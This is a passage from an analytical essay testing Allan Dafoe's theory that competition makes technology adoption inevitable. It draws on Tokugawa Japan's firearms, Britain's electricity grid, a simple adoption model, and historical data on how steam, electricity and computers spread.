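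Dafoe describes several levels of selection, each limiting what can last at the level below. At the lowest level are local circumstances and individual psychology, so two friends in a workshop can build what they like. If they invent a new kind of art and want it to spread everywhere, they will need money, and other people must not oppose it too strongly. An economically viable way of life can still be wiped out if a better-armed neighbour conquers the people who live by it. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above economic and military competition, because a society could win its wars and still exhaust its land. People therefore have the most freedom in small matters and over short periods.

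### Threats that nobody carries out

Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not plan its cities around the risk of a French invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era. But he thought the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics, and that actors usually respond to a threat before anyone carries it out.

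He borrowed the term "vicarious selection" for this from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel, so that bad designs fail there instead of in a full-sized plane. A government can do something similar by imagining what its rivals might do and reforming before they do it. If governments do this, a long peace does not show that competitive pressure was absent.

This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. A minister who buys artillery out of fear of a neighbour looks much like one who buys it out of a belief in national greatness, and Dafoe acknowledged that a critic could always attribute the purchase to ideology. Leaders can also misjudge the threat, because their information about rivals may come from poor intelligence or from arms sellers. Leaders who adopt a technology because of a false alarm feel pressure to do so, even though their country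 does not need the technology to keep its position.

Dafoe also used the theory to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study technology close up, through interviews and archives, tend to find people making choices, while those who study it over centuries tend to find people constrained. He thinks both groups report accurately what they see, because a study of one workshop or decade will rarely include a war, but nearly every society eventually faces one. He compares the dispute to one among scientists who study water. Some have shown that wind makes ripples and others that rocks make waves, and they all laugh at a colleague who says that the water rises when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern but cannot explain how the Moon would cause it.

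The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss long-run patterns, but it does not show what causes them. Dafoe's examples include the steady growth in the speed of transport and the quick return of Germany and Japan to their earlier economic paths after 1945. Competition might explain these patterns, but so might people's desire to travel faster and, in Germany and Japan, their knowledge of how to run the factories they had lost. Long-run studies are also biased toward technologies that spread, because these leave far more evidence than the alternatives people dropped.

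### Japan and the steamships

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately gone against what competition demanded, and he chose Japan.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The island's lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Rival warlords were then fighting for control of the country, and guns played an important part in their wars. The fighting ended under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. They tightly restricted the making and possession of weapons and strictly limited travel and trade.

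According to Dafoe, the shogunate brought everyone who could make firearms to one place and paid them not to make any, until the skill was lost. The arrangement lasted about two hundred years. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could travel against the wind and demanded that Japan open to trade. He said he would return for an answer the next year with more ships.

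About fifteen years of political struggle followed. In 1868, in what became known as the Meiji Restoration, a coalition of reformers overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new government sent people abroad to study Western industry, and within a few years it had built a railway, introduced conscription and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. By 1895 Japan had defeated China in a war, and by the 1940s it was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia. Dafoe concludes that Japan was free to go its own way only as long as the Western powers chose not to interfere.

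Wiblin added that Japan could hold out for so long because it is an island. A state on the Asian steppe would have faced the danger of invasion much sooner. The sea sheltered Japan from that danger until steamships arrived.

Whether Japan supports the strong claim depends largely on who counts as the actor. The shogunate and the samurai class lost their place entirely, but the Japanese state survived. It fell behind in weaponry for two centuries and signed humiliating treaties, yet it was a great power within about fifty years of Perry's visit. A defender of strong inevitability could reply that Japan survived only because it adopted Western technology in time. That is probably right, but the claim then has to allow for a delay of two hundred years.

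The pressure on Japan also came less suddenly than the story of Perry's arrival suggests. In *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, the historian Henry D. Smith II describes as mythology the familiar tale that Perry opened an isolated, despotic country to the world. Japanese fishermen had been meeting foreign whalers offshore, and the shogun's senior council knew more than a month in advance that an American squadron was coming.

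In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade attributes Europe's lead over China in weapons to a century of warfare that ended with Napoleon, while Chinese weapons changed little during a long period of relative peace. That fits Dafoe's theory well. But after losing the first Opium War to Britain, China built shipyards, arms factories and an armoured steam fleet, and Japan still defeated it in 1894–95. Andrade blames that defeat on China's political institutions, not its technology. Adopting the equipment was evidently not enough to keep a country's position, even if refusing it would have been worse.

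### Did Japan give up the gun?

The story that Japan renounced firearms comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to *a giant step back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Perrin believed that the Japanese of around 1600 probably had more and better guns than any European nation and used them more skilfully. In his account, the Japanese then began to give up guns, mostly because the samurai, who had spent years mastering the sword, bow and spear, hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot.

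Historians of Japan have been rejecting this account since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, brought their findings together for English readers, including these counts of guns in the hands of ordinary villagers:

| Place | Year | Villagers' guns |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Major parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 |
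| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

The villages on Shiiba mountain had 955 households in 1745 and nearly one gun for every two of them. In Matsumoto the warriors had 200 guns, far fewer than the peasants they ruled had. Villagers used guns mainly to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops, and village leaders controlled who had them. One man who asked to keep his gun for another year had to hand it over because his neighbours thought him selfish.

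The "sword hunt" of 1588, which writers often cite as the start of Japan's disarmament, also did less than its wording suggests. The edict's first article ordered peasants to surrender all weapons, including guns, but the second mentioned only swords. Enomoto explains that in practice officials were mostly trying to stop peasants from carrying swords, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior.

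Dafoe was therefore wrong to say that Japan lost the technology. MLIT notes that gunsmiths supplied the shogunate throughout the period, and Lauro (2012), in *Displaying authority*, found that guns increasingly appeared away from the battlefield, for example in official pageantry. The scholar Alexander Astroth, quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, defends a narrower version of Perrin's thesis. He argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of firearms, and that peace had not simply made them irrelevant. The gunsmiths' continued work counts against his claim about manufacture, but his claim about improvement is easier to believe, since a government that restricts its gunsmiths and has nobody to fight has little reason to pay for better guns.

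Dafoe's theory survives this correction, because what mattered in 1853 was how Japanese weapons compared with American ones. Japan kept its guns rather than choosing to give them up, but it stopped fighting wars with them, and its weapons fell behind those of countries that were still fighting.

Japan also provides a test of an older determinist claim, that guns created strong states. Between about 1450 and 1800, massed infantry displaced armoured cavalry in Europe, armies grew enormously, and governments became more efficient at raising men and money. Some historians believe that gunpowder caused these changes, but guns and governments developed together in Europe over centuries, so it is hard to tell which drove the other. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, saw that Japan went through similar changes and that guns arrived there in a known year, 1543. The changes should have come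 well after that date if guns caused them, but started before it if the cause was stronger government.

Morillo concluded that the political changes in Japan began before guns arrived. Infantry can stand up to cavalry only if each soldier trusts the next one not to run. That trust usually takes drill, which requires an authority rich enough to feed many men while they train. Daimyo were already building such governments when the Portuguese landed. This is one comparison between two societies that differed in many ways, so it cannot settle whether guns forced similar changes in Europe, but it does suggest that they did not force the changes in Japan. Morillo also describes the daimyo as rivals in a life-and-death contest that steadily reduced the number of independent domains, which is the process Dafoe has in mind. Competition seems to have forced the daimyo to organise, and the well-organised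 ones could then make good use of guns.

### Britain's local power stations

Dafoe took another example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Britain at first had many small, locally controlled electricity systems, which Hughes thought suited British ideas of democracy better than one national system would have. They were also expensive. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Britain kept them until the strain of war made the extra cost excessive, and then built a national grid. He placed this in the Second World War in the interview, but in the First in his earlier article. The First fits the history better, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid.

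Britain's national grid is a good example of competitive pressure wearing down an arrangement that people had political reasons to like, but a weaker example of strong inevitability. Britain had been on the winning side of the First World War with its patchwork of local systems. No foreign power forced it to build the grid, and the government acted because waste had become harder to defend. The grid did not abolish local control at once, and hundreds of municipal and private suppliers went on selling electricity to their own districts until the government nationalised the industry in 1948. The argument was also about how to organise electricity, not whether to have it, since British cities were already using it.

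### Rivalry between states since 1820

A theorist cannot learn how often his theory holds from two cases he picked because they illustrate it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for a general pattern across two centuries.

Most countries import nearly all their new technology, and the people who stand to lose from it usually ask their government to keep it out. Those people tend to be rich and well connected, but Milner and Solstad argue that governments refuse them when leaders fear that falling behind would expose the country to attack or coercion from abroad. In their mathematical model, two states in a disagreement both escalate only if they are fairly evenly matched, because otherwise the weaker one backs down. Serious disputes should therefore be more common when power is spread widely among states, and governments should then do more to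 support new technology.

To measure how widely power was spread, they used a standard index that combines each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The concentration of power in a given year is

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where πᵢ is the share held by state i and n is the number of states. C is 0 if every state has an equal share and 1 if a single state has everything.

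They compared this with the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year they calculated the growth in units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of track. They stopped counting a technology once the country that used it most began using it less, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear to be falling behind.

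Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in C, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of use per person from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 16 years to about 12. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but changes in adoption did not help predict later concentration. The relationship became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy.

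Their case study of Swedish railways shows the mechanism more clearly than the statistics do. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October and dominated the parliamentary session that began in November. Johan August Gripenstedt, who would later oversee railway financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon approved large public investments. The war made defence more urgent but taught Sweden nothing new about railways, since soldiers had known for years that trains could move troops. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

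The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main analysis uses more than 82,000 observations, but concentration has only one value each year for the whole world, so in effect the study compares 188 years. Anything else that changed worldwide over that period, such as the openness of trade or the supply of foreign loans, could explain part of the pattern. The index also measures some of what it is supposed to explain, because a country that adopts new technology will produce more steel and use more energy. Milner and Solstad got much the same result after removing steel and energy, and ran many other checks, but they acknowledge that a state's power is hard to separate from its technology.

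The study also concerns the speed of adoption and was not designed to find out what happened to countries that adopted slowly, which a test of strong inevitability would require. By the same estimates, adoption would still grow by nearly 3% a year if concentration rose by one standard deviation, so much technology spreads even when rivalry is mild. Sweden itself went without state railways for decades and remained independent throughout. The findings are decent evidence that rivalry between states speeds up adoption by an amount that matters over a generation, but they do not show that states which resist are likely to disappear.

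### A model of adoption under pressure

A small model helps to show when competitive pressure leads everyone to adopt. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that many similar rivals are deciding whether to adopt a technology. Adopting brings a benefit b and costs c, so an adopter gets b − c. An actor that abstains loses l times x, where x is the share of its rivals that have adopted and l is what it would lose if all of them had. Adopting is the better choice when b − c is greater than −lx, which means when

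x > (c − b) / l

If c is 5, b is 3 and l is 4, the threshold is one half.

| Share of rivals that adopt | Result of adopting | Result of abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | Abstain |
| A quarter | −2 | −1 | Abstain |
| Half | −2 | −2 | Either |
| Three quarters | −2 | −3 | Adopt |
| All | −2 | −4 | Adopt |

No actor has a reason to adopt if nobody else has, or to stop once everybody has. Both situations are stable, but each actor gets −2 when everybody adopts and 0 when nobody does. After everyone has adopted, each actor could truthfully say that abstaining would have been worse for it, but this does not mean the group was bound to end up there.

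In this case, adoption depends heavily on what the actors expect. If each believes that more than half of the others are about to adopt, each will adopt, and the belief will prove correct. Langdon Winner warned about this self-fulfilling prophecy, which gives anyone selling the technology a reason to describe it as inevitable.

With other numbers, the pressure makes no difference to the decision. If b is greater than c, adopting is always better than abstaining. For example, if b rises to 6, an adopter gains 1 whatever its rivals do, so the technology will spread even if nobody feels threatened. If c is greater than b + l, abstaining is always better. For example, if c rises to 8 and b is still 3, an actor whose rivals have all adopted loses 4 by abstaining and 5 by adopting.

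As with the freight companies earlier, a good reason to adopt does not amount to strong inevitability. With the original numbers, an actor whose rivals have all adopted has to adopt too only if it could not survive a loss of 4, so a firm with no savings may have to adopt a technology that a rich firm could refuse.

The model assumes that adopters are unaffected by what their rivals do. This doesn't hold for weapons, since a country that buys missiles is still worse off if its neighbour buys them too. Suppose that b is 6 and c is 5, and that adopters also lose 3x. An adopter now gets 1 − 3x and an abstainer gets −4x, so adopting is better at every value of x, yet everyone gets −2 if all adopt and 0 if all abstain. This is the usual picture of an arms race, and people who describe AI development as a race often mean something like it. Restraint is much harder to maintain here than in the original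 model, where an agreement mainly has to reassure people, since nobody gains by breaking it while most others keep it. In the arms race each party gains by cheating, so somebody has to catch and punish the cheats.

### Objections to selection arguments

Even if competition works as Dafoe describes, it may be too weak or too slow to settle a particular decision. His theory allows for decades or even centuries of peace before a stronger neighbour turns up. If the chance of such a test is 1% a year, a society has about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century and an 82% chance of avoiding one for twenty years. Dafoe can fairly reply that even a small yearly risk is worth preparing for, because a society that fails the test may not get another chance. But that is a reason to weigh the risk against the burden of preparing, and a society that can do so still has a choice.

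Competition can also leave several designs in use, because it removes only those that do badly enough to lose. Morillo points out that medieval foot soldiers held off cavalry with axes, spears, lances and longbows. Milner and Solstad cite the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's observation that countries have reached the technological frontier through very different policies. The foot soldiers all needed some way to stop a horse, but their weapons varied, so competition is better at explaining why armies need a capability than why they need a particular weapon.

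Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, granted for the sake of argument that every social practice of interest has spread because of some advantage, but denied that this assumption usually teaches researchers anything. Biologists who study an animal's behaviour can ask whether it helps the animal find food, avoid predators or attract mates. A human practice can also spread through prestige, conformity, migration or sheer appeal, and these pressures often conflict. For example, some people may move to the United States for its capitalist economy, while others may join the Islamic State because it rejects capitalist modernity. Researchers cannot rerun history with one pressure removed to find out which mattered. Historians had already worked out the cases where selection is plainly the right explanation, such as the Mongol horsemen's conquest of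 much of Asia.

This objection is stronger against grand theories of cultural evolution than against Dafoe's theory, because he names the pressures he means. Bagg himself accepts that pressures involving food, fertility and force are nearly always present, though he doubts they are always the most important, especially in the modern era. Dafoe could add that even if his point sounds obvious, it needed making because many scholars of technology had stopped taking such pressures seriously.

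The claim that the national grid replaced local power stations because it was fitter is circular if the only evidence of its fitness is that it replaced them. Bagg does not think the idea of fitness has to be circular, since a practice can have a real tendency to spread before it has spread. But the idea is useless until someone says what that tendency consists of. In practice, this means choosing a measure that does not depend on who won, such as the cost of a unit of electricity or the range of a gun. Perry's steamships were clearly superior by measures of this kind, but many claims about the competitive advantages of a whole way of life are not based on any such measure.

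Finally, rivals can agree to change the payoffs. In the original model, a fine of 1 on every adopter would raise the threshold from one half to three quarters, and a fine of more than 2 would make adoption a mistake even for an actor whose rivals had all adopted. Milner and Solstad mention that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology, and suggest that such cooperation is easier when a few states hold most of the power.

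Tokugawa Japan is a less familiar example. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would use guns against the other, though both had access to them. Villagers took guns to protests but fired them only as signals. Lords rarely fired on villagers, partly because the shogunate punished it and partly because a lord who did so would lose standing with the people he governed. By the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally banned lords from shooting at protesters who had not used guns themselves. The understanding seems to have held for most of the period, with at least one exception, an uprising in 1637–38 in which both sides shot to kill.

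That restraint depended partly on a central government that could punish anyone who broke it. The shogunate could not punish the United States, so its rules could not protect Japan from Perry's ships.

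## How completely did steam, electricity and computers spread?

Steam, electricity and computing are the best examples of strong inevitability, and every rich country today uses electricity and computers. But all three took decades to spread, and many firms stayed in business for years while using little or none of them. In the United States, steam engines did not supply more power than water wheels until about ten years after Commodore Perry's steamships reached Japan in 1853.

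### Steam and the water mills

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still had almost half of all British steam power, while farms had hardly any.

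Most people who ignored steam in 1800 had good reason to. Engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that his did with 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century did with about 5, and engines of the early twentieth century did with 2. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until boilers improved in the 1840s. Crafts estimates that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about 80 years after Watt's engine.

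Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that estimates like these leave out many engines. They rely partly on returns by government factory inspectors, who recorded three silk manufacturers in Suffolk in 1870, although a trade directory had listed 14 silk mills there the year before. Bottomley compiled his own census of Suffolk's engines and found far more steam power than the inspectors had. He also argues that water and wind could not always have replaced steam, because some jobs needed it even when they needed little power. Suffolk is one farming county, so it can't establish the national total, but the inspectors' omissions probably made steam look rarer than it was across the country. A higher total for 1870 would do little to change the evidence that steam spread slowly before 1830.

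The best evidence on what happened to businesses that stayed with the old technology comes from American flour and lumber mills. For *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) digitised about 80,000 surviving census records of individual mills from 1850 to 1880 and matched mills by name and place from one census to the next. At first, about 29% of new mills used steam, compared with 8% of the water mills that had survived from the previous census. Both rates rose by more than half over the period, but new mills remained about four times as likely to use steam as the surviving water mills.

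A miller who already had a dam, a pond and a wheel could not easily sell them. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching to steam cost a mill about two months' revenue, and that roughly 90% of this was money already sunk in water power. New mills had no such investment to lose, but many small ones still chose water because a steam engine was expensive to buy and run, however little flour the mill ground. If such a mill grew, steam might have suited it better ten years later, but by then its owner had also sunk money in a dam and a wheel. This "recurring lock-in", as Hornbeck and colleagues call it, slowed the spread of steam even though mills opened and closed all the time. *Gaining Steam* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports the model's estimate that about 25% of mills used steam in 1870 and just over 40% in 1900. In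 the model, steam would have reached a 30% share more than two decades sooner without the cost of switching.

Steam put pressure on mills that did not adopt it. Where less water power was available, steam spread faster and established mills closed more often. In counties one standard deviation below the average for water power, the survival rate of mills between 1850 and 1860 was 24% lower, although the milling industry was growing faster there. In the model, the arrival of steam made existing mills less valuable overall, even counting their option to switch to steam.

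Adopting steam did not guarantee a mill's survival. Steam mills were larger than water mills on average but more likely to close, probably because they had higher fixed costs to cover in a bad year. Milling was also precarious whatever the power source. Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, so few millers in 1850 had much reason to care which power source would dominate by the end of the century.

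### Electricity and the factory floor

Electricity spread faster than steam, but most of its benefits also came late. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how this arrangement limited how factories were laid out and run. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts all turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop an entire floor.

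American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most initially replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. From the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Later they put a motor on every machine and took the shafts down.

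The figures below show how electric motors spread through American factories. The horsepower figures come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, and the shares for 1899, 1909 and 1929 come from Devine.

| Year | Factories' own engines and water wheels (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors running on purchased electricity | Motors' share of capacity for driving machinery |
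|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 37% | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 36% | 25% |
| 1919 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 57% | About half |
| 1929 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 64% | 78% |

Until the First World War, factories generated most of their own electricity, often by connecting a steam engine to a generator. Many owners therefore used steam engines and electric motors together for years.

Motors saved energy, but energy was a small expense. Fuel made up between half a percent and three percent of the cost of a typical product, so a factory that cut its coal use by a quarter would lower its total costs by less than 1%. Manufacturers gained much more by rearranging their factories. Once the shafts were gone, they could place machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes across the whole floor, and keep one department open at night without powering the rest of the factory. In 1901 the engineer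 F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same machines, workers and floor space. Those reports came from manufacturers who had chosen motors and were describing their success to other engineers, so they probably overstate the gains.

The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. By 1900, American industry had used dynamos (electric generators) for decades without any surge in output. David argued that a factory built around shafts could not get the full benefit of motors, and that its owner had little reason to demolish a building that still worked. The better layouts spread as companies built new plants and as architects, engineers and managers learned how to design and run them. He considered such transitions path-dependent,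 so their timing depended on what people had built earlier and could not be predicted from the motor's merits.

David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the rapid growth of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. In the figures Devine uses, output per hour of work rose by about 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by about 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879 but rose by half in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is a strong candidate, but it wasn't the only change that affected them all. Immigration to the United States fell sharply in the same period, for example, which gave every employer a reason to economise on labour.

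Some older factories that never reorganised were still using electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s, including a shoe factory in Maine that did so until 1962. Any survey would have counted that factory as electrified, though for decades it had lacked the changes that made electricity so valuable elsewhere.

### Computers and the paperless office

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought Solow expected too much of computers. By the estimates he used, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam had added in Britain in any period he studied. Part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts thought that part was small. After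 1995, American productivity growth roughly doubled for about a decade, then slowed again.

Computers spread through the population about as fast as electric motors spread through factories. About 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and about half in 2000. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, compare the United States with Japan to show that even advanced economies do not all take up a general-purpose technology equally. They calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005, when Japan had the second-largest economy in the world. Their count leaves out the many Japanese who went online by mobile phone, so the gap in actual use was probably smaller.

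People were also often wrong about what computers would be used for. In the 1970s business magazines predicted an office with almost no paper, but American offices used more paper over the next quarter of a century because computers and printers made documents so easy to produce. Webvan, an American online grocer founded in the 1990s, went bankrupt in 2001. It needed many more customers than it could find at the time, and online grocery shopping took about two more decades to become ordinary. Believing in 1999 that the internet was inevitable would have done little to help someone decide whether to invest in Webvan.

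### A technology can arrive without much use

Counting the countries that have a technology can hide how little some of them use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measured separately how late technologies reached each country and how intensively people there used them. The study covered 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries.

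They did this by fitting a curve to each country's use of each technology. Leaving out the adjustments for income and wages, the curve is

log of use = h + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to reach the country. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the country must have started recently, and this lets the two economists estimate D even when nobody recorded the first use. What remains is the height of the curve, h, from which they calculate the intensity of use.

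| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Across all 25 technologies, the average lag was 42 years and the average intensity was 47% of the Western level. The intensity figure is a model estimate that already adjusts for poor countries buying less of most things, so it doesn't mean the average country had 47 computers for every 100 in the West.

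Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, and fastest outside the West, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. Non-Western countries' intensity of use, relative to Western countries', was about 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented, which compounds to about 40% over a century. The decline was not smooth, as the figures for cars and computers show. Comin and Mestieri note that a single drop for technologies invented after about 1860 could also describe the pattern, though a steady decline fits somewhat better. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

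These differences go along with large differences in income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an increase in the ratio by a factor of about 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put only the estimated lags and intensities into their growth model, the simulated ratio grew by a factor of 2.9. Late arrival accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 15 technologies and 166 countries, they attributed about 40% of the variation in income per person to intensity of use.

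The findings do not explain why use diverged. Bad roads, scarce credit or a government that protects established businesses could keep people from using a technology and also make the country poor in other ways. The findings therefore support the view that heavy use of major technologies is part of how countries become rich, but they do not show that a poor country would catch up if it received the equipment.

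If adoption means any use at all, nearly every country adopts the major technologies, and newer ones arrive sooner than older ones did. But countries differ widely in how much they rely on these technologies, and those differences account for most of the economic gap between countries in the twentieth century. How much a country relies on a technology is therefore probably more important for its government to track than whether the technology has arrived.

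### Why Russia could not electrify its army

The risk of losing a war gives countries a reason to close such gaps in their armies. Ding and Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare from the mid-nineteenth century to the First World War. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power through many separate uses and through industrial productivity, but that the largest effects still come late.

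Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and systems for aiming and firing guns, which were less dramatic than contemporaries had expected. Writers in the 1890s had predicted electric rays that would transform war, and in 1911 a magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. The new equipment took a long time to come into regular use. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Electricity also made factories better at mass production, and in the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

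Armed forces depended on civilians for most of this. Shortly before the war, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians who could do the same work made about $100. The army had used direct current in its coastal forts, but it switched to alternating current because commercial power companies had done so and a separate system cost too much.

Russia tried hard to keep up. Its military funded research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms, and it did well in a few specialised areas. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, which it could no longer get when war broke out in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg that year had only 25 telephones. Russian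 troops also lacked the training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

To check whether Russia was bad at all new technology, Ding and Dafoe also looked at its record with submarines, which have few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first one designed to lay mines. Ding and Dafoe conclude that electricity required a broad base of industry and skilled workers, whereas a small group of experts could build and run good submarines.

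The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the electrical industry from that of national wealth. Even a poor country can pay for 18 submarines by concentrating its money on them, but telephones for millions of soldiers are expensive whatever its priorities. Russia might therefore have shown the same contrast if its problem had been general poverty. Either explanation counts against the idea that a general-purpose technology quickly evens out military power because civilians everywhere can buy it, a view Ding and Dafoe attribute to the political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz.

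Russia's experience also shows that strong inevitability overlooks the ability to adopt, because it assumes that an actor can adopt a technology simply by deciding to. The Russian military had decided to adopt electricity but lacked the engineers and factories to do it. A country can be under intense pressure to adopt a technology and still be unable to.

Ding and Dafoe apply their theory to artificial intelligence, which they consider a likely successor to electricity. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That estimate is probably too late, since the delays have been getting shorter. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a large effect on productivity and electricity about 40, and he thought computing had been quick by comparison. Ding and Dafoe's point about breadth is easier to accept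 because it doesn't depend on a specific date.

### Economies over decades, firms over years

The strong claim is best supported for whole economies over several decades. Comin and Mestieri use a list of 17 Western countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew up for other purposes, so it does not define a serious economy by its technology. All 17 came to rely on electricity and computers. Countries that used the major technologies less fell far behind them in income. Those countries survived, and most became richer, so the claim holds only if losing one's place means falling out of the group of rich countries.

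Even for economies, the claim may hold only for a certain period. At the start of the twentieth century, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and it could reasonably have been said that no industrial country could manage without them. Within thirty years, electric motors had taken over most of that work. A country that built its first factories in 1930 still needed mechanical power on a large scale, but it could get it from motors without ever installing the line shafts used in steam-driven factories.

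The claim mostly fails for single firms over a few years. Water mills competed with steam mills for decades, and the owners of old factories put off rebuilding them until it suited them. *The effect of mechanisation on labour* (Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, 2023) found that revenue, wages and employment in nineteenth-century France grew more in industries that adopted steam than in those that did not. But a comparison of industries cannot show what happened to a single firm that did not adopt steam when its rivals did.

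An economy can switch completely to a new technology even if no existing firm is forced to adopt it. Suppose 5% of firms close every year for reasons unrelated to technology, and every replacement firm uses the new machine. After thirty years, only about 21% of the original firms would remain, so at least 79% of firms would use the machine even if no old firm had ever switched to it or failed for not having it. The adoption curve would look as steep as if competition had driven the holdouts out of business.

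Real industries fall somewhere in between. New steam mills put some older mills out of business, especially where water was scarce, and a company that hoped to last fifty years would almost certainly have had to electrify at some point. How soon it had to electrify depended on what it already owned and where it was located. A miller with a good stream in 1850 could correctly predict that steam would keep spreading through American milling for the next fifty years and still be right to build a water wheel.

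## Which technologies persist although most actors decline them?

The clearest evidence against strong inevitability would be a technology that remains available and offers a real advantage, but that most actors able to use it have declined. Nuclear weapons come closest to fitting this description. Civil nuclear power, supersonic airliners, human cloning and leaded petrol each partly fit it, and Amish communities decline dozens of ordinary technologies.

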